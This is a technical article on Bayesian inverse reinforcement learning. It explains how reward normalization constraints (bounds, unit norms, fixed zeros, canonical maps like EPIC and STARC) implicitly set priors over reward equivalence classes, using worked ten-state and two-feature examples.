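# Reward normalization constraints as hidden priors in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

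## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and the rewards that behavior cannot tell apart

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for good behavior. Economists have worked on much the same inverse problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, for instance to recover what workers value from the job offers they accept. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard models of the two fields lead to identical equations.

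A record of behavior hardly ever singles out one reward function. Doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, and so does adding one unit of reward at every step, forever. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning deals with this by computing a probability distribution over reward functions. But some reward functions remain indistinguishable however long the record is, and their relative probabilities in the posterior come entirely from the prior. Researchers often choose that part of the prior for convenience. They limit rewards to an interval, fix the length of a weight vector, or set the reward of some state or action to zero, so that the posterior has a finite total and the sampling software works.

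A reward equivalence class is a set of reward functions that all give any possible data set the same likelihood. A normalization constraint, such as a bound, a unit norm or a fixed zero, restricts which reward functions are considered. The constraint's hidden prior is the unstated distribution it implies over the classes and over the members of each class.

### The decision process and the demonstrator

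A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. At each step the agent, in state s, picks an action a, collects its reward and lands in a next state s′. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts with weight γᵗ. The Q-function gives the value of taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. For the optimal policy, and for rewards that depend on the state alone, it satisfies

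Q∗(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′), with V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s, a),

where the sum runs over the next states s′.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a demonstrator who knows these Q-values and mostly, though not always, acts on them: the probability of choosing a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ∗(s, a)). The rationality parameter β (they write α) sets how strongly the demonstrator favors better actions. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach the optimum. Given the reward, the choices are independent of one another, so the likelihood of a record D of state–action pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) is a product of softmax terms,

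L(D | R) = Π exp(βQ∗(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σₐ exp(βQ∗(sᵢ, a)),

and Bayes' rule gives p(R | D) ∝ L(D | R) p(R).

Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood's denominator as a constant Z and then drop it, although it is a sum over actions that changes with the reward. Taken literally, their posterior is proportional to exp(β Σ Q∗(sᵢ, aᵢ)) times the prior. Adding c to every reward raises every Q-value by c/(1 − γ). With twenty recorded actions, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the literal formula under a flat prior makes the shifted reward e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as probable as the original, though both predict the same behavior. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) write out the sum in full, and the likelihood has the invariances described below only in that form.

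For the prior, Ramachandran and Amir mostly treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution, and they list five candidates:

- uniform on the box −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax, for someone with no opinion about the rewards;
- flat over all real reward vectors, p(R) = 1, for someone who does not want to name an Rmax either (an "improper" prior, meaning that its total mass is infinite);
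- Gaussian around zero, for problems in which most states have negligible reward;
- Laplacian around zero, for the same kind of problem;
- a Beta distribution between 0 and Rmax with peaks at both ends, for planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest low ones.

The last of these priors fits its purpose rather badly. With x = r/Rmax, its density is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), which is symmetric, so a high-reward state is as likely as a low-reward one. For adventure games, they also build a prior that ties the rewards of neighboring states together. They justify all these choices by what rewards tend to look like in practice, not by which differences between rewards can be determined from the data.

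### Ten states and a goal

In a small example with ten states, the demonstrator can, with certainty, move from any state to any other or stay put. Nine states have reward b, and the tenth, the goal, has reward b + 1. The task never ends.

For any reward function on these states, V∗(s′) = R(s′) + γ max V∗. The second term is the same for all ten destinations, so the Q-values of two moves differ by exactly γ times the difference between the rewards of their destinations. The demonstrator therefore moves to s′, from wherever it stands, with probability

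exp(βγR(s′)) / Σ exp(βγR(s″)),

where the sum runs over all ten states. With γ = 0.9 and β = 5 it moves to the goal with probability e^4.5/(e^4.5 + 9), about 0.91, and to each of the other states with probability about 0.01. The number b has dropped out. With b = 0 the goal is a prize in a neutral world; with b = −1 every state hurts except the goal. No quantity of demonstrations distinguishes these two descriptions.

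### What leaves the likelihood unchanged

Positive scaling multiplies the reward R by a constant c > 0. An offset adds the same constant to the reward of every state or step. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, takes any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. A fourth change assigns arbitrary rewards to states that the demonstrator never visits.

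Shaping looks like the strangest of these, but two lines show why it has no effect on choices:

Along any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms telescope: Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀).

So Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action a, and exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels from the softmax.

In an infinite-horizon discounted task, adding a constant c to every reward is a case of potential-based shaping, because the constant potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ) adds c at every step.

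The transformations that matter depend on the data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) derived the invariances of many data sources for infinite-horizon discounted tasks with unlimited data. The table follows their theorems, except for the row on trajectories of equal length, which is calculated from their formula for returns because they left comparisons of restricted length to future work.

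| Data | Positive scaling | Offset | Potential shaping | Arbitrary rewards in unvisited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely, as long as leaving the usual path does not become attractive |
| Softmax over Q∗, β fixed | No | Yes | Yes | Only in states the demonstrator cannot reach |
| Softmax over Q∗, β unknown | Yes, if β shrinks by the same factor | Yes | Yes | Only in states the demonstrator cannot reach |
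| Noisy preferences, trajectories of equal length, β fixed | No | Yes | Only if all trajectories share one potential at the start and one at the end | Yes, where no compared trajectory goes |
| Noisy preferences, trajectories of unequal length, β fixed | No | No | No, if any two fragments may meet in a comparison | Yes, where no compared trajectory goes |

An optimal demonstrator's behavior rules out the fewest reward functions. In the ten-state example, the demonstrator always moves to the goal, and every reward function with its single highest value at the goal explains that equally well, whatever the other nine values are. These reward functions form an equivalence class that fills a region of the ten-dimensional reward space.

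A noisy demonstrator narrows the set of possible rewards much further, because the frequency of mistakes depends on how much reward they lose. If the goal exceeds the other states by two units instead of one, with β still at 5, the probability of moving there rises from 0.91 to 0.999. So if β is known, enough data also determines the scale of the reward. If β is unknown, the scale can't be determined this way, since a gap of two units with β = 2.5 also gives 0.91. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of inverse reinforcement learning for travel behavior, likewise states that rescaled rewards are observationally equivalent when the noise scale changes to match.

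Preferences work differently because the judge sees whole trajectories. In the usual model, the probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their discounted returns. Adding a constant c to the reward adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an n-step trajectory, so the offset cancels only when the two trajectories have the same length. Skalse and colleagues consider the extreme case of comparing a single step with an empty trajectory, whose return is zero. The step's reward is then the log odds of preferring it, divided by β. If β is unknown or the judgments are noiseless, the preferences no longer determine the reward's scale in either preference row.

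As *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes, the constant shift in the offset column is innocuous only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose the ten-state task ended when the demonstrator reached the goal, with no reward afterwards. The best plan would be to go there at once if b = −1, but to stay away forever if b = 1, since each further step elsewhere would give a reward of 1. The offset would then change the demonstrator's behavior, although no demonstration could detect it in the endless version of the task.

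### Nothing else is free

Shaping leaves behavior unchanged. The harder result is that, for a demonstrator with softmax noise, no other change to the reward does. Kang states the current form of this result, which is that two bounded rewards on state–action pairs produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) for the economic version and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) for the machine-learning version. The result holds for a "soft-optimal" demonstrator, who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness and so takes future noise into account when valuing an action. The 2007 demonstrator instead computes Q∗ as if all later choices were going to be optimal. Skalse and colleagues find the same invariances for both demonstrators, so this difference does not affect the ambiguity. In the ten-state example, the two even behave identically.

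Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem to continuous states and actions over a finite horizon, where rewards are identifiable up to shaping and up to changes on state–action pairs that the demonstrator visits with probability zero. They also treat rewards that are linear in a weight vector, r = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩, the form used in most practical work. The directions in which θ can move without affecting behavior form a linear subspace that is the same at every θ, so the equivalence classes are parallel lines or planes.

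Rewards in the same class can look very different. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the logarithm of the policy is always a member of the class. In the ten-state example, this logarithm, multiplied by 1/β to account for the noise level, gives a reward of −0.02 for each move to the goal and −0.92 for each move anywhere else. The prize is gone and every move is penalized, but a soft-optimal demonstrator behaves exactly as before.

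Methods that return a single reward must choose one from the class of rewards that behavior cannot tell apart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the different algorithms as different principles for making that choice, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a least-squares rule for it. A Bayesian method has no such step, which is perhaps why the choice is easier to miss in Bayesian work.

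### Rewards that depend on the state alone

Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state, because records of behavior give little information about the value of individual actions and they wanted to avoid overfitting. This also removes most of the shaping freedom. A shaped reward has the expected value R(s) + γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s), which is a function of the state alone only if E[Φ(s′) | s, a] is the same for every action available in s. A constant Φ always meets this condition, so the reward can still be shifted by a constant. Other potentials meet it only by coincidence. In the ten-state example, each action leads to a different state, so Φ must take the same value on all ten, and the class shrinks to the line of rewards that differ from the original by a constant.

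Two actions with sufficiently different effects are usually enough for this, because they supply as many equations as Φ has unknown values. Kang gives the general condition: state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when no other potential passes the test. The condition fails, for example, when the agent does not influence part of the state. If the weather changes on its own, any potential that depends only on the weather has the same expected next value under every action, so the corresponding shaping remains possible. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a negative result for such problems. It also shows that watching several experts pursue one reward in different environments can shrink the class but cannot remove the additive constant.

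Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive a condition that a policy must meet before a state-only reward can explain it, and some policies do not meet it. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state is therefore a substantive claim about the demonstrator, whereas fixing the reward's offset in an endless task only selects among descriptions of the same behavior.

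### Flat directions and improper posteriors

Write a reward function as a pair (u, v), where u names its equivalence class and v its place within the class. The likelihood depends on u alone, so

p(u, v | D) ∝ L(D | u) p(u) p(v | u).

Bayes' rule leaves the last factor unchanged. If the ten rewards in the example have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√10, independent of the differences between them. The average still has that distribution after a million demonstrations, whatever the true value of b.

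With the flat prior from the 2007 list, the posterior has equal density all along the infinitely long offset line, so it cannot be normalized. This follows from the identifiability theorems and also holds for linear rewards, where a flat prior on the weights has infinite mass along each of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's flat directions. A sampler on such a posterior drifts along the line and never converges. The posterior mean reward, which Ramachandran and Amir prove to be the right reward to plan with, does not exist. Their guarantee of fast sampling is for a uniform prior on a box, where this problem cannot arise.

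The data do inform differences between rewards, so a flat prior on those differences, ignoring the offset, can give a proper posterior if there is enough data. In the ten-state example with β fixed, a flat prior on the nine differences makes the posterior for the ten move probabilities a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the numbers of recorded moves to each state. This distribution is proper only if every state has received at least one move, which takes the demonstrator about 280 moves on average at β = 5. Until then, the reward of an unvisited state can fall toward minus infinity while the likelihood keeps rising slightly. A bound on the rewards therefore has two separate effects when the record is of ordinary size. It makes the offset line finite, and it limits differences between rewards that more data would eventually have determined.

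## How a constraint becomes a prior

A normalization constraint selects one member of each equivalence class and determines how much prior probability each class receives. People adopt constraints to make the selection, and the weighting is a side effect that depends on exactly how they impose the constraint.

In the ten-state task, each class is a line of rewards that differ by a constant, and the rewards that satisfy a constraint form a slice across these lines. If the constraint sets the reward of state 1, an ordinary state, to zero, the representative of the goal example gives 0 to the ordinary states and 1 to the goal. If it sets the goal's reward to zero, the ordinary states get −1. If it sets the average reward to zero, the ordinary states get −0.1 and the goal gets 0.9. The demonstrator behaves identically under all of these rewards, so the constraint so far only determines which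 reward represents the class.

Suppose the ten rewards have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero, and two researchers both set the reward of state 1 to zero. The first draws all ten rewards and subtracts the first from each of them. The second fixes state 1 at 0 and draws the other nine from the original prior. Both methods always satisfy the constraint, but they give state 1 different probabilities of being the best state. For the first researcher the probability is 1/10, by symmetry. For the second it is 1/512, because all nine other draws must be negative. The best state is the same for every reward function in the class, and behavior reveals it, so the second researcher has accidentally adopted a strong prior against state 1 on a question that behavior can answer.

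Subtracting the first reward from every reward in a draw projects the prior, moving each draw to the representative of its equivalence class. Keeping the other nine densities unchanged instead conditions the prior on the slice where the first reward is zero.

### When a constraint is harmless

Let c(R) be the representative of R on the slice. Suppose the slice meets every class exactly once, the likelihood depends only on the class, and the prior on the slice is the distribution of c(R) when R is drawn from the unconstrained prior. Then the constraint does not change the posterior of any quantity that is constant within each class.

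The proof needs only a substitution. Without the constraint, the posterior expectation of f is

E[f | D] = ∫ f(R) L(D | R) p(R) dR / ∫ L(D | R) p(R) dR.

Since R and c(R) belong to the same class, f(R) = f(c(R)) and L(D | R) = L(D | c(R)). Both integrals are therefore averages over p of functions of c(R). If R is drawn from p, then c(R) is a draw from the projected prior, so the same ratio gives the posterior expectation on the slice. Taking f to be the indicator of an event extends this result from expectations to whole distributions.

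The argument requires only that c keep each reward inside its class, which is slightly weaker than the stated condition. A slice that meets some classes several times therefore also preserves f, though it leaves some ambiguity.

The demonstrator's policy is such an f, and so is the agent's response to losing some of its options. The difference in value between two policies is another; *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that it is the same for every reward in the class. The guarantee holds only for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the demonstrator acted. If either changes, rewards in the same class generally no longer agree on which policy is better or by how much. The guarantee also does not cover the reward of a particular state, which varies within the class. For that reward, a slice replaces any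 uncertainty in the prior with a single value.

Each part of the condition can fail. Fixing the scale of a weight vector by setting w₁ = 1 misses every class in which the first weight is negative or zero. Requiring unit length misses only the zero reward, which matters if the prior gives positive probability to a demonstrator with no preferences. With a noisy demonstrator and a known β, the likelihood depends on the length of the weight vector, so requiring unit length makes an assumption about the demonstrator instead of choosing among equivalent descriptions. An improper prior that is flat along an infinite offset line has no projection, since every class would receive infinite mass. Someone who starts from such a prior has to specify a prior over the classes directly.

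Another approach is to compute the unconstrained posterior first and then project its samples. *Posterior Projection for Inference in Constrained Spaces* (Astfalck, Sen and colleagues, 2018) develops this as a general method, moving each sample to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. That point generally has a different likelihood from the sample, so it is not obvious that the result is the posterior of any prior. *Bayesian Semiparametric Longitudinal Inverse-Probit Mixed Models for Category Learning* (2021), which projects the parameters of a model of human learning in this way, relies on a theorem that such a prior exists when the constrained set is closed and convex, under a mild further condition. Astfalck and colleagues describe it as an empirical Bayes prior, meaning one that draws on the data. Projection within equivalence classes is easier to justify because, by the substitution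 above, updating and then projecting gives the same answer as projecting the prior and then updating. The result is therefore the posterior of the projected prior.

### Projection, conditioning and truncation

Truncation, the other common way to impose a constraint, sets the prior to zero outside some region and renormalizes. It therefore keeps part of each class instead of a single point. Ramachandran and Amir's box prior is a truncation of the flat prior.

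Astfalck and colleagues illustrate the difference between truncation and nearest-point projection with a normal distribution whose parameter must be non-negative. If the unconstrained posterior has mean 0 and variance 1, truncation leaves a half-normal distribution with mean 0.80 and no probability mass at zero. Projection puts half the probability exactly at zero and gives a mean of 0.40. In this example, the two procedures move probability between parameter values that the data could distinguish. For reward classes, the relevant quantity is how much of each class survives the constraint.

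With u for the class and v for the place within it, as before, the class weights are:

- after projection, p(u);
- after truncation to a region T, p(u) times the share of the class's prior mass that lies in T;
- after conditioning on a slice, p(u) times the density p(v | u) at the point where the slice crosses the class, and times the local thickness of the thin layer that stands in for the slice.

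Truncation thus leaves the class weights unchanged when the region keeps the same share of every class, as does conditioning when the extra factors are the same for every class. In the ten-state task, for example, conditioning on an average reward of zero doesn't change the class weights, because the average of the ten Gaussian rewards is independent of their differences. Conditioning on a reward of zero for state 1 does change them, because it penalizes every class in which state 1's reward is far from the average. This penalty produced the 1/512.

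A reward with two features shows how far the procedures can diverge. Let the reward be w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are features of what the agent does, and give the weights independent normal priors with mean zero and variances 1 and 4. The demonstrator is optimal, so the length of the weight vector has no effect on behavior and only its direction, the angle θ, matters. In polar coordinates the prior density is proportional to

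r exp(−r² h(θ)/2), with h(θ) = cos²θ + sin²θ/4,

where r is the length. On the first axis h = 1, and on the second h = 1/4.

Projection onto unit length divides each draw by its length, which amounts to integrating the prior over r from 0 to infinity. The integral is 1/h(θ), so the density along the second axis is 4 times that along the first. Conditioning on a shell of thickness ε around the unit circle, and letting ε shrink to 0, sets r = 1 and gives exp(−h(θ)/2), for a ratio of exp(3/8), or about 1.45. Truncation to lengths of at most 1 integrates over r from 0 to 1 and gives (1 − exp(−h(θ)/2))/h(θ), for a ratio of 1.19. This ratio is much lower than 4 because the disk keeps 39 percent of the prior mass along the first axis but only 12 percent along the second, where most of the mass lies at lengths above 1.

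These ratios have observable consequences. Suppose the demonstrator chooses one of four moves, with features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the task then ends. It picks a move along the second axis exactly when |w₂| > |w₁|.

| Procedure | Density at angle θ, up to a constant | Second axis relative to first | Predicted probability of a move along the second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto unit length | 1/h | 4 | 70% |
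| Conditioning on a thin shell | exp(−h/2) | 1.45 | 56% |
| Truncation to length at most 1 | (1 − exp(−h/2))/h | 1.19 | 53% |

Without any constraint the prediction is also 70 percent, as the harmlessness condition requires. If other data favor the second axis by a factor of 3, the probabilities become 88, 79 and 77 percent. The gap narrows only because all three probabilities are approaching 100 percent, and the odds still differ by the same factors as before.

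Projection guarantees that the normalization adds nothing to the prior over classes, but not that 70 percent is the right answer. The variances of 1 and 4 may have been chosen for convenience, and projection preserves the prior they imply whether or not it was carefully considered.

### Conditioning on a set of probability zero

The figure of 1.45 assumes a shell of even thickness, and conditioning has no definite meaning without such an assumption. The elementary definition of conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B), becomes 0/0 when B has probability zero, as the unit circle does under any prior with a density on the plane. One can replace B with a thin layer around it and let the layer shrink, but *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) points out that different heuristics of this sort lead to different values, a problem known as the Borel–Kolmogorov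 paradox.

*A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) gives a compact example in which the same prior and the same event lead to different conditional distributions. Take two independent standard normal variables X₁ and X₂ and suppose they are equal. Conditioning on X₁ − X₂ = 0 gives X₁ a density proportional to exp(−x²), which peaks at zero. Conditioning on X₁/X₂ = 1 gives it a density proportional to |x| exp(−x²), which vanishes at zero.

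Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, explain the discrepancy geometrically, using the mirror-image event in which the two variables sum to zero. Pairs whose sum is nearly zero form a strip of constant width around a line. Pairs whose ratio is nearly −1 form a double wedge that widens with distance from the origin, so points farther out get more weight, which produces the extra factor |x|. A suitable choice of shape for the region around the line can produce almost any conditional distribution.

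In the two-weight example, a seemingly harmless preprocessing step changes the layer. Suppose a researcher first standardizes the weights to z₁ = w₁ and z₂ = w₂/2, so that both have variance 1, and then conditions on the same unit-length vectors as before. These vectors form an ellipse in the new coordinates. A layer of even thickness around the ellipse becomes twice as thick at the second axis as at the first when converted back to the old coordinates. The density ratio therefore rises from 1.45 to 2.91, even though the prior, the constraint and the demonstrator are unchanged.

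For the same reason, "uniform on the slice" is an incomplete description of a prior. On the unit circle, it might mean uniform in the angle. It might also mean drawing w₁ uniformly between −1 and 1 and setting w₂ to plus or minus √(1 − w₁²), which makes the density in the angle proportional to |sin θ|, falling to zero at the first axis. The probability that the second weight is larger in magnitude is 50 percent under the first reading and 71 percent under the second. Adding a constraint can bring the ambiguity back even after "uniform" has been defined. Suppose three weights are uniform by area on the unit sphere, and the second feature turns out to be irrelevant. Conditioning on w₂ = 0 leaves the other two weights uniform on a circle, but conditioning on w₂/w₁ = 0 favors directions in which w₁ is large in magnitude.

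Flat densities on flat slices are an exception. In the ten-state task, a flat density over the nine free rewards gives the same weighting of classes whichever state the researcher sets to zero, because the change of coordinates scales the volume of every region by the same factor. The only problem is that the density integrates to infinity.

There are principled ways to remove the ambiguity. Bungert and Wacker restrict the density to the set and measure the set by its ordinary length or area, which corresponds to a layer of even thickness. They prove that conditioning on a function gives the same result when the function's gradient has constant size along the set, as it does for distance from the origin on the unit circle. Trésor and Lukashchuk reach the same conditional distribution on smooth surfaces by penalizing distance from the set more and more heavily and taking the limit. This limit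 is unique once someone has chosen a metric, the rule for measuring distance. They insist that the metric is part of the model, alongside the prior. That seems right because, as the standardized weights show, whether a layer has even thickness depends on the units, and the features of a reward rarely have natural units.

Neither proposal settles which metric suits a reward function. Trésor and Lukashchuk can appeal to how a measurement works, and they show in a controlled experiment that ignoring its geometry can give badly calibrated posteriors. Bungert and Wacker likewise advise conditioning on the measured quantity itself whenever there is one. But a demonstrator's weight vector has length 1 by convention, not because anyone measured it, so conditioning on that length, with any metric, treats a convention as evidence. This is the best argument for projection, which treats the constraint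 as a relabeling and needs no layer around the slice. Someone whose beliefs are about directions to begin with has no unconstrained prior to project. They can state a density on the circle directly, provided they also state what it is a density over.

### Canonical representatives

Research on comparing reward functions has produced explicit maps from a reward to a representative of its equivalence class. Their designers wanted to define distances that ignore irrelevant differences, not to build priors. But any map that keeps each reward within its class can also project a prior when applied to each draw from that prior.

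EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is a distance that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed to ignore shaping and positive scale. Its canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the researcher chooses a distribution for the random states S and S′, which are independent, and another for the random action A. If shaping lowers R(s, a, s′) by Φ(s), it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, and subtracting that average restores the loss. The term for leaving s′ does the same for γΦ(s′), and the last term cancels constants. EPIC then compares two canonical rewards by their correlation, which ignores scale.

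The ten-state rewards depend only on the current state, so the formula reduces to γ(R(s′) − R̄), where R̄ is the average reward under the chosen state distribution. If that distribution is uniform, every move to the goal earns 0.81 and every other move earns −0.09, whatever the value of b. If it puts half its weight on the goal, these values become 0.45 and −0.45. The map therefore removes the ambiguity, but the representative it returns depends on an arbitrary choice of state distribution.

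EPIC also leaves in place some differences between rewards that do not affect behavior in a known environment. Gleave and colleagues wanted a comparison that holds in any environment, so they count rewards as equivalent only if they lead to the same behavior whatever the transition probabilities are. When the environment is known, more rewards are equivalent, because a reward that depends on the next state can shift value between the possible outcomes of an action without changing behavior, as long as its expected value stays the same. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) call this S′-redistribution and note that EPIC does not standardize it. A posterior projected by EPIC would therefore still contain directions that the data cannot inform. The projection might even spread this uncertainty to the rewards of other transitions, because EPIC's formula averages over transitions that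 cannot happen, and no amount of data reduces the prior uncertainty about their rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) similarly criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside the data that trained them, where their values are inaccurate.

STARC, or Standardised Reward Comparison, uses linear maps that remove both shaping and S′-redistribution, and then divides the result by a norm to remove scale. The zero reward stays at zero, since it has no length to divide by. One such map, value-adjusted levelling, fixes any policy π and returns

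c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where S′ now follows the environment's transition probabilities. This is the advantage of action a over the policy's average, so the representative averages to zero under π in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* arrives at the same object from the economic side: fixing the reward's average under a reference policy in every state singles out one member of each class. If that policy always takes the same action, the constraint is the familiar one of a base category with reward zero.

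Another option is to take the smallest member of the class, which Skalse and colleagues prove to exist and to be unique for any weighted Euclidean norm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) both adopt it as their standard. Calculated for the ten-state example, before any division by a norm, the representatives look like this:

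| Representative | Entering the goal | Staying at the goal | Leaving the goal | Any other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, b = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EPIC, uniform distributions | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Levelling, uniformly random policy | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Levelling, policy that always moves to the goal | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Smallest Euclidean norm | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.09 |

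All the rows predict the same behavior, but someone who read them as descriptions of what the demonstrator wants would reach different conclusions, including that nothing is ever rewarded.

These maps are linear as long as they leave scale alone, so they carry a Gaussian prior to another Gaussian on a smaller space, and the weight of each class is easy to write down. Dividing by a norm makes them nonlinear, and the weights are then harder to write down. The choice of norm can also strongly affect how well a distance between rewards tracks regret, the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. Skalse and colleagues tested various distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC's usual version had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and levelling with the same Euclidean norm had 0.86. When they paired EPIC's canonical form with norms based on the largest entry, the correlation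 dropped to 0.05.

*Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses a canonical map for a different purpose. Its method, BO-IRL, searches for reward parameters with high likelihood while evaluating as few as possible, since each evaluation requires solving a planning problem. It fits a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of an unknown function, to the likelihoods computed so far. The kernel determines how much one evaluation affects the estimate at another point. Standard kernels depend on the distance between parameters, so they treat two rewards that differ by a large offset as unrelated, even though the two have equal likelihoods.

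BO-IRL therefore first maps each reward to a number between 0 and 1 for each expert trajectory τ,

ρ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / (exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))),

where R(τ) is the discounted return and the sum runs over randomly sampled trajectories with the same start and length as τ. An offset adds the same amount to every return and cancels. Shaping adds γᴸΦ(s_L) − Φ(s₀) to a trajectory of length L. The part for the shared start cancels too, but the part for the end state s_L cancels only if the trajectories also end in the same place, and otherwise fades as they get longer. Rewards that depend on the state alone are safe at any length, because such rewards can differ by shaping only through a constant.

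BO-IRL's map preserves differences in reward scale. With a single comparison trajectory whose return is one unit lower than the expert's, ρ is 0.73, and doubling the reward raises it to 0.88. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that the map sends all policy-invariant rewards to one point. This is consistent with their noisy model of the demonstrator, in which doubling the reward changes the likelihood, but the claim fails for rewards that share only an optimal policy. With few expert trajectories, the map can also merge rewards that are not equivalent, because it produces too few numbers to distinguish all the classes. The map lets the search recognize equivalent rewards, but it assigns no prior probability to the classes, because the kernel encodes beliefs about the likelihood surface.

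## Bounded reward ranges

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes the uniform prior on the box from −Rmax to Rmax as the most popular reward prior in this field. Ramachandran and Amir recommend it to anyone who is "completely agnostic" about the rewards. It truncates the flat prior to the box, so it weights each equivalence class by the size of the part inside the box.

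With a noisy demonstrator and a known β, each class in the ten-state task is a line of reward vectors that differ only by a constant offset. Let ρ be the range of the rewards, the highest minus the lowest. The offset can vary over an interval of length 2Rmax − ρ while every reward stays within the box, and this length is the weight of the class. If Rmax = 1, the class of the goal example has range 1 and weight 1. The class for a demonstrator who is indifferent between all states has weight 2, a class with range 1.9 has weight 0.1, and a class with range above 2 has weight 0.

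The box gives each class of weak preferences more weight than each class of strong ones, but it favors strong preferences overall because many more classes have a large range than a small one. For n states, the vectors of reward differences with range at most ρ fill a volume proportional to ρⁿ⁻¹, so the prior density of the range is proportional to ρⁿ⁻²(2Rmax − ρ). For ten states, the mean range is 9/11 of the maximum, and the probability that the range is at most half the maximum is 11/1024, or about 1 percent. With Rmax = 1, the range in the goal example is exactly half the maximum. Someone who chooses this box to avoid taking a position therefore assigns about 99 percent probability to preferences stronger than those in the example.

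A larger box would make the weights of any two given classes nearly equal, because 2Rmax − ρ would then hardly depend on ρ. It would also make the typical range even larger.

### The shapes that a box favors

If β is unknown, only the shape of the reward distinguishes one class from another. To find the weight of a shape, write the reward vector as R = c + tu, where c is the offset, t > 0 is the scale, and u is a vector of length 1 whose entries sum to zero. The vector u is the shape. Zero-sum vectors form a space of n − 1 dimensions, so in these coordinates a small volume of reward space is proportional to tⁿ⁻² dt dc times a small area on the sphere of shapes. At scale t the offset can vary over a length of 2Rmax − t·range(u), which gives

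weight(u) ∝ ∫ tⁿ⁻² (2Rmax − t·range(u)) dt = (2Rmax)ⁿ / (n(n − 1)) · range(u)^−(n−1),

where the integral runs from t = 0 to t = 2Rmax/range(u), the largest scale that fits. The bound Rmax enters only as a factor common to all shapes. Making the box larger therefore does nothing to the relative weights.

Among vectors of unit length, density is higher for those with a smaller range. With ten states, a pattern of five high and five low rewards has entries of ±1/√10 and a range of 0.63. The single-goal pattern has one entry of 9/√90 and nine of −1/√90, for a range of 1.05. The half-high, half-low pattern can therefore be stretched 5/3 times as far before it reaches the reward bounds. Since the volume of a narrow cone grows with the ninth power of its length, the density at this pattern is (5/3)⁹, or about 99, times the density at the single-goal pattern.

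The ratio rises steeply with the number of states. It is 1.5 for four states and about 7 million for twenty.

Density here means probability per unit of area on the sphere of shapes. Any density needs a reference measure, and area is a reasonable one because every shape has the same density if the ten rewards are independent Gaussians with mean zero and a common variance. The same point can be made without a reference measure. Under the box, once the highest and lowest rewards are given, the other eight are independent and uniform between them. One state stands above all the others by more than half the range only if all eight fall in the lower half, which has probability 1/2⁸ = 1/256. A researcher who expects a task with one clear goal would hardly call this prior an expression of ignorance.

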